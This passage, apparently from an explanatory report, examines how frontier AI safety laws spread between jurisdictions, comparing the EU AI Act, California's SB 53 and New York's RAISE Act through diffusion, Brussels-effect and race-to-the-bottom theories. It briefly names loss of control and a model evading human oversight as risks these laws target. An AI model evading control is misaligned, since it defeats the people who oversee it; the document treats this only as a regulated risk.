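# How AI safety regulation spreads, or fails to spread, between countries

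## What it means for a rule to spread, and which AI safety rules are at issue

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They require developers to assess, reduce or disclose severe risks, or to report to the authorities when something goes wrong. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon and a developer losing control of its model. The European Union put such duties into its AI Act in 2024. California passed its own law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed one that December.

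Other governments now have to decide whether to follow, and they will influence one another's decisions. They watch one another, compete for the same companies and put pressure on weaker partners. Political scientists call this process policy diffusion and have traced it in pension reform, capital taxation, investment treaties and women's suffrage.

### Diffusion, convergence and harmonisation

Diffusion is a process in which one government's policy choice changes the chance that another government makes the same choice. Convergence is growing similarity between countries' rules, whatever its cause. In *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, Gilardi (2012) insists on keeping the two apart because convergence is only a possible outcome of diffusion.

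Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a power grid, causing a blackout in two countries. Within a year, both pass laws that require developers to test their models for hacking ability before release. Their rules have converged, but if each legislature reacted to the blackout without knowing what the other was drafting, neither rule has diffused from one country to the other. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, call this independent problem-solving and compare it to people opening their umbrellas in the same rainstorm.

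Diffusion can also happen without convergence. For example, a government might study its neighbour's law, conclude that the law failed and drop its own bill. It has responded to the neighbour's choice, but the two countries remain different.

Harmonisation is convergence produced by an agreement that obliges countries to adopt common rules. The EU AI Act is an example because, as an EU regulation, it directly binds companies in all 27 member states. Portugal and Germany have the same rules for frontier models because both belong to the EU, whatever either thinks of the other's policies. A count of how many jurisdictions have adopted the rules should therefore include the EU once.

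Holzinger and Knill measure convergence by the standard deviation of a policy across countries, which falls as the countries become more alike. The average shows whether rules have become stricter or laxer. Suppose three countries give developers 3, 15 and 27 days to report a serious incident. If the deadlines move to 10, 15 and 20 days, the countries have converged but the average is still 15. If they move to 2, 3 and 4 days, the countries have converged and their rules have become stricter on average. Both measures apply to laws as written, and Holzinger and Knill warn that adopting a programme is "a poor predictor of its implementation".

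### Four mechanisms, and a complaint about the list

Most of the research sorts influence between governments into four mechanisms.

Learning means that a country adopts a policy because results elsewhere changed its view of how well the policy works. For example, a legislature that doubts the value of incident reports would doubt it less if regulators abroad had used them to catch a dangerous flaw.

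Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar countries have it, without weighing its results. The government adopts the law for the standing it brings.

Regulatory competition means setting rules to attract or keep firms, investment or market share that could go to another country. It can loosen rules, as when governments undercut one another's tax rates, or tighten them, as when exporters must meet a strict market's standard to sell there.

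Coercion occurs when a country adopts or drops a policy because a stronger state or institution attaches rewards or penalties to the choice. The usual examples are International Monetary Fund loans that depend on economic reforms and EU membership that depends on adopting EU law.

Gilardi includes coercion in this list because much of the literature does, though he thinks it strictly does not belong, since pressure from above is not influence between equals. Other political scientists object that scholars assembled the four inductively from separate bodies of work rather than deriving them from a common theory. In their view, the list gives too much weight to calculating governments of equal standing and too little to shared beliefs, parties and expert networks that work across borders, and unequal power.

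The categories also overlap. *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi, 2009) points out that a government learning in a hurry looks to prestigious countries, much as a government emulating others does. They add that a market can punish a government as effectively as a powerful state can, which makes competition harder to distinguish from coercion.

This overlap can make it hard to tell why a country adopted a rule. A small country might copy the EU's duties for AI developers because its ministers admire the EU, trust that officials in Brussels did the analysis, or hope for easier access to the European market. The statute would look the same in every case. A single mechanism may also affect some governments more than others. Meseguer and Gilardi complain that most statistical studies assume all governments are equally keen to learn and equally sensitive to competition.

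### How researchers tell influence from coincidence

The workhorse of the field is the event-history model, which estimates the chance that a country adopts a policy in a given year if it has not done so already. The researcher makes one entry per country per year and drops each country once it has adopted. A common version is:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b·X + r·S

*h* is the chance of adoption that year. *X* stands for conditions at home, such as national income, the party in power or the size of the technology industry. *S* measures what other countries had done by the year before. If *r* is clearly above zero once *X* is in the model, that is evidence that other governments' choices mattered.

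Researchers put most of their thought into *S*, the spatial lag. It is a weighted average of other countries' policies, with weights chosen to reflect a theory of who influences whom. Suppose a country sends 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its exports to three partners, and the first and third have passed the law. If the weights are export shares, *S* is 0.7. If only geographic neighbours are given weight, *S* would be zero when none of them has passed the law.

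Gilardi describes a study of bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors. The study used weights of this kind to identify economic rivals. A country that exported coffee to Europe was more likely to sign a treaty when other exporters of coffee to Europe had signed, but not when countries selling steel to North America had. A general enthusiasm for treaties does not easily explain that pattern.

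A more direct method is to compare the text of two laws, by eye or with software, and look for shared passages. In a case that Gilardi retells, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and kept Venezuela's own name on the list.

Copied text is about the best evidence that one law influenced another, but it rarely shows why the drafters copied it. Searching for it also misses cases where drafters borrow an idea and write it in their own words. And two laws may match because both drew on a third document.

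The statistician Francis Galton raised that last difficulty at an anthropology conference in 1889, after hearing a paper that compared marriage customs across many societies. He objected that some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case the speaker was counting copies of one original as separate pieces of evidence. The difficulty of knowing whether cases are independent is now called Galton's problem.

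Galton worried that copies would be mistaken for independent cases, and students of diffusion also have to worry about the reverse. A common shock can cause that mistake, as in the blackout example, and so can similar domestic conditions. Rich democracies with large technology sectors trade heavily with one another, and they might well have regulated AI at about the same time even if each had been isolated from the rest. In the model above, *S* would then rise just before each adoption, and *r* would come out positive even though no country had influenced another.

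Researchers have partial remedies. Adding a separate term for each year to a statistical model absorbs shocks that hit every country at once, but not shocks that hit only some of them. Adding a term for each country absorbs lasting differences in the level of its policy. Gilardi passes on a warning that these terms don't fully solve the problem, since the country terms do not capture differences in how policies change. Qualitative researchers instead read drafts and committee records and interview officials, looking for when policymakers began to consider a foreign law.

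The choice of subject also biases the research. Meseguer and Gilardi note that scholars have mostly studied policies that spread explosively, which makes diffusion look more normal than it is. Frontier AI safety rules have so few adopters that an event-history model could estimate almost nothing, so for now the evidence has to come from the texts, the dates and the drafting record.

### The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

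*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose AI to the EU AI Act. The Act covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. All developers of such models must provide some basic documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

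Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group.

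Article 55 sets out what the developer then has to do:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

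The EU amended the Act on 27 July 2026, delaying the rules on high-risk uses (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment also adds prohibited practices, allows more processing of personal data to check for bias, and gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That role includes sole oversight of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

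Article 55 is short, and a developer could read "assess and mitigate" in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that states which levels of risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must normally use independent evaluators too. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay", from 2 days for a serious disruption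 of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The enacted text, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and counts computing used for later fine-tuning towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates.

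A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the risks it finds, secures its unreleased models and handles models used only inside the company. The statute sets no level of acceptable risk, so each company in effect writes the standard the state will hold it to. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months.

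The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, a model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that California's two central terms, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. So although the two laws share a general design, California may not require a report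 of an event that must be reported in the EU.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act originally covered models that had cost more than $100 million to train, a test that has since been replaced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to Davis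 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Text comparison works well on the rewrite, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident repeat California's almost word for word, and so do the ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. The statement of purpose also follows California's, with small cuts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical.

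New York kept some provisions of its own. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and share its costs. The office can write further rules, so the two states' requirements may diverge again.

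| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations (presumption) | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
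| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 clearly influenced New York's law, but New York cannot have learned from SB 53's results, because Hochul settled on a rewrite in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect. Emulation is a plausible explanation, since California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. New York may also have wanted to spare AI companies a second set of rules, and we can't tell from the text alone which counted for more.

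This is also an easy case for a rule to spread, because two states of one federation share a language, a legal tradition and largely the same companies. They share a federal government as well, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

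### Rules on models and rules on uses

Most AI legislation governs what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or running a companion chatbot, rather than the technology itself. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the majority of state AI laws, which target bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and ZwillGen (2025) finds the same split among state bills. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, separates rules focused on the technology from rules focused on its applications and classes the EU AI Act as a hybrid. The Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, follow a separate timetable from its duties for general-purpose models.

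The two kinds of rule can spread differently because they bind different people. A law on hiring software binds employers. Every country has them, and they can hardly move abroad to escape the law. Existing labour and discrimination authorities can often enforce it. A frontier safety rule binds a few developers, most of them in the United States or China. Schwab and colleagues observe that governments elsewhere must deal with models built by companies they can neither license nor tax. Such a government has to consider that a developer might withhold its product, and how the developer's home government might respond.

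Legislators also have less evidence about whether laws to prevent AI catastrophes work. Biased hiring tools regularly produce complaints and court cases, so a government can see whether a law abroad helped. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one under SB 53 doesn't show whether the law works. Governments therefore have less to learn from each other, and imitation, competition and pressure have more influence on which rules they adopt.

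## The view that large markets carry strict rules abroad

A government can tighten the rules companies follow in other countries without persuading or threatening anyone, if enough companies want to sell to its people. Those companies have to meet its rules to sell there, and once they have paid to do so, they may find it simplest to follow the same rules everywhere they sell. If this account holds for frontier AI, the duties the EU places on developers could change how they treat users in Kenya or Peru, even if neither country passes a frontier safety law.

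### From Delaware to California

The argument began as a reply to people who feared a race to the bottom, in which governments compete for business until every country has weaker rules than it wants. The standard example came from American company law. A company can register in any US state and do business in all the others, so states competed for registration fees by loosening their rules. Delaware, whose rules suit managers best, won that competition. Critics of globalisation expected countries to loosen their rules on pollution and working conditions in the same way.

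The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can also make rules stricter, which he called the California effect. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, describe it as the opposite of the Delaware effect. When a large, rich market has strict environmental or consumer rules, foreign manufacturers change their products to sell there, and then they want the same rules at home. With one standard in both places, they can make more of the same product, which is cheaper, and rivals that never exported would have to pay to meet the standard.

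These exporters often end up on the same side as environmental campaigners. Vogel and Kagan call such a coalition "Baptists and bootleggers", an American term that refers to the preachers and illegal alcohol sellers who both wanted the sale of alcohol banned.

California offered companies access to its customers, while Delaware offered only a registration, which a company could get elsewhere without losing any customers. Research on trade supports the idea that the buyer matters. Greenhill and co-authors found that labour rights in exporting countries depend on the labour rights of their trading partners rather than on the exporters' overall openness to trade. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found a similar pattern in car emission standards.

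Vogel and Kagan cite two conditions, from the political scientist Miles Kahler, that must hold for a large market to spread strict rules abroad. First, the large market has to prefer strict rules. In finance and telecommunications, a country like the United States may prefer loose rules and export those. Second, the strict rule must not add more to a company's production costs than the company saves by working to similar standards in both markets.

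### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thought earlier scholars had collected examples of this effect without establishing its scope, and she wanted to explain when it occurs. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the European Union can set rules for global business without treaties or other governments' cooperation. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version, lists five conditions and argues that a jurisdiction must meet all of them to have this effect.

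A country needs a large market to spread its rules this way, because companies can refuse to sell there. If a small country demanded costly safety tests, developers might withdraw, and its people would lose the product. Leaving the EU would cost developers far more, because they would lose a market of about 450 million consumers.

A large market does little to spread rules abroad without regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. If a company can safely ignore a rule in Europe, it won't have a compliant product to sell in other countries.

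The rules also have to be stringent. Suppose one country requires incident reports within 15 days and another within three. A company can satisfy both by reporting every incident within three days, so only the stricter deadline affects what it does. This works only if the rules are compatible. A company can't comply with both rules if one country requires it to publish its safety tests and another forbids it.

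Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule must apply to inelastic targets, which can't easily move out of its reach. If one country restricts a financial trade, investors may move their capital and make the trade in another. Consumers mostly stay where they are, and few would move abroad for access to a better chatbot. The EU applies its product rules where a product is sold, so a developer can't escape them by moving its offices from Paris to San Francisco.

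The last condition, non-divisibility, gives a company a reason to obey EU rules outside the EU. The other four ensure only that it obeys them within the EU. Non-divisibility holds when law, technology or cost prevents a company from keeping different standards for different markets. A manufacturer can easily print a warning only on the boxes it sends to Germany, but if it has had to redesign the product inside, it may prefer to run a single production line.

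When all five conditions hold, Bradford expects a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. A de jure Brussels effect follows if governments outside the EU write EU-style rules into their own law. Like Vogel, Bradford expects exporters to lobby for such laws, but she stresses that governments often leave their laws unchanged.

Strictly speaking, the de facto effect isn't policy diffusion, because no second government has chosen to adopt the rules. It may still do more for safety than a copied statute, which can go unenforced. In Bradford's sequence, companies change their conduct first, so they already comply with any law that follows.

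Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, had argued that disputes between large powers produce rival standards. Bradford replies that where her conditions hold, companies follow the stricter power, whatever the other prefers. A government that wants weak rules can't prevent this by keeping its own rules weak, and adopting even stricter rules than the EU's would move it further from what it wants. If she is right, American developers could end up following European safety rules in the United States even while Washington objected to them.

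### The choice a company faces

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn the theory into two business decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the strict market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or to choose differentiation, which means selling different versions in markets with different rules. In simplified form:

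Stay in the strict market if P > C.

Then sell one version everywhere if A < D.

*P* is the company's profit in the strict market before compliance costs, and *C* is the cost of complying there. *A* is the cost of applying the rule to all its other sales, including any sales it loses because customers elsewhere like the compliant version less. *D* is the cost of keeping two versions: duplicated work, checking which customers should get which version, and separate paperwork for regulators in other countries.

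*C* does not affect the second decision, because the company has to pay it either way. A very expensive duty can therefore spread around the world while a cheap one stays in Europe.

Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in the EU and faces two possible duties. One would require it to write a technical file for each business customer and keep it up to date. The other would require it to remove hazardous biological research from its model's training data.

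| Invented figures, € million a year | Documentation duty | Training duty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the EU before compliance (P) | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of complying in the EU (C) | 10 | 60 |
| Cost of applying the duty to other sales (A) | 30 | 40 |
| Cost of keeping two versions (D) | 2 | 200 |
| Cheapest choice | Two versions | One version |

The developer stays in the EU in both cases. Under the documentation duty, writing files for customers elsewhere would cost €30 million, while checking where each customer is and giving files only to European customers would cost €2 million, so it gives files only to European customers. Under the training duty, offering two versions would cost €200 million, because it would require a second training run, a second round of safety tests and two sets of updates. The developer instead sells the filtered model everywhere, which costs it €40 million in lost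 business from biologists.

The two decisions are linked, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge. Suppose the developer earned only €80 million in the EU. Staying would cost €60 million to comply with the training duty and another €40 million in losses elsewhere, for a total of €100 million. The developer would do better to leave the EU and sell the unfiltered model everywhere else, even though its EU earnings exceed the cost of compliance alone. Staying is worthwhile exactly when *P* exceeds *C* plus the smaller of *A* and *D*.

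Sales outside the EU affect the outcome too. If they grew sixfold, the loss from selling the filtered model everywhere might grow to €240 million, while the cost of a second training run would hardly change, so selling two versions would be cheaper. The EU's influence therefore depends on its share of the world market as well as its absolute size, and may weaken as other markets grow.

Siegmann and Anderljung explain the difference between the two duties by when the developer has to fork the system, or split it into separate versions. A developer designs a system, collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular tasks and then builds an interface. A rule about the interface allows a late fork. Tesla, for example, reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update to comply with rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. If a rule covers training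 data, the company has to fork early and do almost every later step twice.

However, duties on the same subject can differ in whether they spread. Siegmann and Anderljung expect many documentation duties to spread, because a company that has written a manual once can give it to everyone at almost no cost, and some customers will welcome it. The documentation duty in the example stays in Europe because each new customer needs a new file.

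The EU's duties for frontier models differ in how easily a developer can limit their effects to Europe. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office, those tests cover every country that gets the same model. The developer also can't protect the model's weights from theft only for Europeans if the same weights serve everyone. But if the tests reveal a problem, the developer might be able to address it with a filter that applies only to European users. Whether frontier models are divisible in practice therefore depends partly on which safeguards the developer chooses.

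### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their report in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's April 2021 draft dealt mainly with uses of AI such as hiring, policing and medical devices. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, though amendments then under discussion would have added some.

They keep the outline of Bradford's theory but change three parts of it. They widen market size to include the structure of the market, because only companies that sell in several countries can carry a rule from one to another. The EU's chemicals regulation spread abroad through a highly international industry, but its rules on metals did not spread, since most metal companies sell only within their own region. They also consider how customers outside the EU respond to a compliant product, since those customers can often buy a non-compliant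 one instead. Finally, they replace non-divisibility, which sounds like a yes-or-no condition, with the comparison of costs described above.

On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more, and a few multinational companies dominated the industry. But the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk, and many of those were for governments or for local businesses such as credit scoring. They thought the effect was most likely for products that companies already design for the whole world, such as medical devices. They also thought it likely for some general-purpose models, if compliance required changes to training.

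Siegmann and Anderljung add that EU law could change products sold elsewhere even if a company has not decided to sell one version worldwide. A company that looks for risks because EU law requires it to may find a fault that also affects its American customers. It would then have difficulty telling an American court that it had no reason to suspect a problem. This could push the company to fix the fault everywhere, though they note that it could also encourage some companies to keep their European products separate.

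For the de jure effect, they describe four channels:

- Through the blueprint channel, a government copies EU rules because it expects them to suit its own aims. This covers both learning and emulation.
- Through the multilateral channel, the EU promotes its approach in international standards bodies and negotiations.
- Through the de facto channel, companies that already follow EU rules lobby other governments to impose them on everyone.
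- Through the conditionality channel, the EU makes access to its market easier for countries with equivalent rules, or otherwise puts economic pressure on them. This is a form of coercion.

They considered the first two channels the most promising. Conditionality seemed implausible because the draft had no clauses that rewarded equivalent foreign laws. They found only one clear case of lobbying turning a de facto Brussels effect into law, in which a European scheme for environmental audits led to an international standard.

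That is thin support for a step that both Vogel and Bradford rely on, and companies' incentives help explain why. A developer that sells one filtered model everywhere would like its domestic rivals to bear the same cost. A developer that has kept two versions would rather not have a strict law at home, because it would lose the cheaper one. Even a developer with a single model gains little from lobbying for such a law if its main rivals also sell in Europe and have already adapted.

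Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely, because they did not expect the United States to adopt stricter AI rules than the EU. They also doubted that companies would follow Chinese rules abroad, since many already sold separate products in China. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to copy the EU, and expected any EU influence on American law to come through the states, especially California.

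### Which forecasts events have overtaken

The changes between the draft and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 matter most for frontier AI. The final Act includes duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the part of the forecast that Siegmann and Anderljung hedged most heavily now concerns binding law. They had also worried about enforcement, which the draft left to national authorities with an expected 1 to 25 extra staff per country. The final Act makes the AI Office responsible for enforcement on general-purpose models, and the office has hired its own legal and technical experts (Almada, 2025, *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*).

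Most of their detailed forecasts concern the high-risk uses, and those remain largely untested because the EU delayed the relevant rules in July 2026.

Siegmann and Anderljung were only partly right about the United States. California did pass a law, SB 53, as they thought it might, but it does not copy the EU's rules, and New York followed California rather than the EU. A state that wants frontier safety rules can now choose between the EU's model and California's, which is lighter and comes from the place where many of the companies concerned are based. Siegmann and Anderljung had mentioned that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones, but they mainly compared the EU, the US and China.

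The forecast about Washington has held in its intended sense, since the federal government has not exported stricter rules. But it did not cover attempts by Washington to loosen other countries' rules. By March 2025, Almada could cite an action by President Donald Trump that signalled resistance to EU regulation deemed unfair. Kahler's condition covers this case, because a large market that prefers weaker rules may export them.

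According to Almada, China has largely developed its own approach to regulating AI, which counts against the expectation that it would borrow from the EU more readily than the United States would. Siegmann and Anderljung saw signs of this independence in 2022, when Chinese regulators were already writing rules for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content.

Training costs have risen since 2022, which strengthens their argument. They put the cost of training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, at about $4.6 million. New York's original frontier bill was written for models that cost more than $100 million to train. At that price, a second training run for one market is much less attractive, so rules that affect training should be more likely to spread.

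Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, tested the nearly final Act against Bradford's five conditions and also expected only a partial effect. But they found the conditions unusually favourable for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU imposed stricter duties on these models than other jurisdictions did. Developers had little room to dispute their models' classification, since the Commission and the computing threshold determine it. Few companies could afford to build such models, and many others built products on them, which made separate European versions costly.

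Almada and Radu wrote in February 2024, before California's SB 53. The EU is still stricter in most respects, but California sets the shorter deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents. A company that wanted a single global procedure would have to combine the requirements of both laws rather than adopt only the European ones.

### Limited reach, exported defects and complexity

Alex Engler doubted that the EU AI Act would reach as far as European politicians hoped. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), he agreed that it would affect manufactured goods that contain AI, because a factory saves money by making one version of a product. He expected the same of international platforms. LinkedIn, for example, recommends jobs and candidates using data from a network of users across many countries, and it would struggle to run a separate system for Europe.

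Most other software is easier to split into separate versions for different markets. A company that builds tools for screening job applications may already train different models for different languages and employers. Engler saw no reason for it to pay for human oversight or careful data cleaning where no law required them. He also pointed out that foreign companies and governments help write the technical standards the Act depends on, so the rules that do spread won't be purely European.

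Siegmann and Anderljung accept much of this and make a similar forecast for local and government uses. They are more cautious than Engler about platforms, since LinkedIn could meet some requirements with shallow changes that only Europeans would notice. They are also less sure that websites everywhere would tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, because a company can easily show that notice only in Europe.

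Engler's analysis is a weaker objection when applied to frontier models. He wrote before the Act included duties for them, and a frontier model is more like LinkedIn than hiring software because customers in many countries use the same underlying system. His point about shallow changes still applies to whatever a developer adds on top of the model.

Almada and Radu think the Act will have influence abroad, but they worry about what it will spread. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. So the EU based the Act on its power to regulate the single market, and wrote it largely as a product safety law. Such laws define risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That definition suits a faulty machine better than a system that slightly disadvantages the same group in thousands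 of small decisions. The Act's requirements are also abstract, which leaves AI companies and private standards bodies to decide what they mean in practice.

If companies apply these rules worldwide, people elsewhere may take compliance as proof that a system respects their rights. Governments that copy the rules also copy their gaps. Almada and Radu add that the EU tried to make a treaty more like the Act while it was being negotiated at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. In their view, this threatened to weaken a treaty that might have filled some of those gaps.

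Almada and Radu supply most of a reply to their own argument. Other countries don't share the limits on the EU's powers, so they can borrow the safety rules and add rights of their own. According to Almada, Brazil's AI bill takes its framework from the EU and strengthens the protection of fundamental rights. But countries with few technical experts, which are the least able to spot the Act's flaws, may find it easier to copy the Act whole.

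For frontier safety, the complaint is less about rights than about mistakes in general. Biological weapons and cyberattacks fit a product safety law better than discrimination does, although nobody has good data on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But if the EU has set a threshold in the wrong place, a strong Brussels effect would spread the mistake. For example, if models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations turn out to be dangerous, developers around the world might have built their testing around a threshold that misses them.

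The Act's complexity is a further obstacle. It has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and Almada argues that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, even if they want to. Companies may also lobby against copying rules they find burdensome, and some legislators would rather develop their own approach than follow the EU's.

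These obstacles hinder the de jure effect far more than the de facto one. People can use a model that its developer has tested to European standards even if their country has no AI regulator. Nor does their government have to copy all 113 articles, since the duties for frontier models take up only a small part of the Act. But a country that relies on companies' voluntary compliance has no law to enforce. If the EU relaxes a rule, or a developer finds a cheaper way to keep two versions, people in that country lose the protection.

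## The view that competition between countries weakens rules

The fear of a race to the bottom, which Vogel set out to answer, leads to the opposite forecast for frontier AI. On this view, strict AI rules put a country at a disadvantage, which gives other countries a reason not to follow it and gives that country a reason to loosen its rules.

### Cary and Winter on Delaware

William Cary, an American law professor, made the argument famous in a 1974 article about Delaware. Managers choose where a company registers, and Cary argued that states were trying to attract them at shareholders' expense. He called this a "race for the bottom" and proposed a federal minimum standard.

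Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, replied that investors would notice if a state's law let managers enrich themselves. Companies registered there would struggle to raise money, their share prices would fall, and a buyer might take them over. Managers therefore had good reason to choose a state whose law served shareholders.

Cary and Winter agreed that competition loosened the rules, but disagreed about whether that was bad. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, argues that the phrase "race to the bottom" confuses a race to laxity, which produces weaker rules, with a race to undesirability, which produces worse results. If a country drops a useless reporting duty to please investors, its rules become weaker but the results don't get worse.

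Winter's defence works only if the people a bad law hurts can punish companies for choosing it. Shareholders can do this by selling their shares. But most of the people an AI-assisted attack might hurt are neither shareholders nor customers of the developer, so they have no similar way to punish it for choosing a country with weak safety rules.

### The case for letting governments compete

Economists had a more general defence of competition between governments. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people choose among towns much as shoppers choose among products. Some will pay high taxes for good schools, while others prefer low taxes. If people can move, towns have to offer what residents want without wasting their money.

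Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, applied similar reasoning to pollution in 1988. In their model, investors can put their capital in any town, but workers stay where they are. Each town sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Workers are more productive and earn higher wages in a town with more capital, so a strict pollution limit can lower wages by driving capital away.

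Suppose that tightening the limit by one step would give residents cleaner air worth €50 million a year to them, but would drive away some investment and cost them €45 million in wages. The town should take that step, but it should stop there if the next one is worth €40 million and costs €48 million. All the costs and benefits fall on the town's residents, so the limit that is best for them is also best for the country. Competition also pushes the tax on capital down to the cost of the services that businesses use, such as fire protection.

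Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, used this model in 1992 to attack the usual justification for federal pollution rules. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) compares a state to a shop that sells the right to locate within its borders, with taxes and regulations as the price. Since we usually want shops to compete, he thinks people who object to competition between states should have to explain why states are different.

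Revesz also doubts that a common minimum standard would end a race. Suppose one state has lax pollution rules and strict worker safety rules, while another has the reverse. If the federal government makes both states strict on pollution, the first loses its advantage and may weaken its worker safety rules to keep its factories. To stop the race altogether, the federal government would have to set every rule and tax.

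Governments that agreed on safety tests for frontier AI could still compete through subsidies, copyright law or cheap electricity. But if the tests prevented a catastrophe, the agreement would be worth having even if governments then spent too much on subsidies.

### Where the efficiency result breaks down

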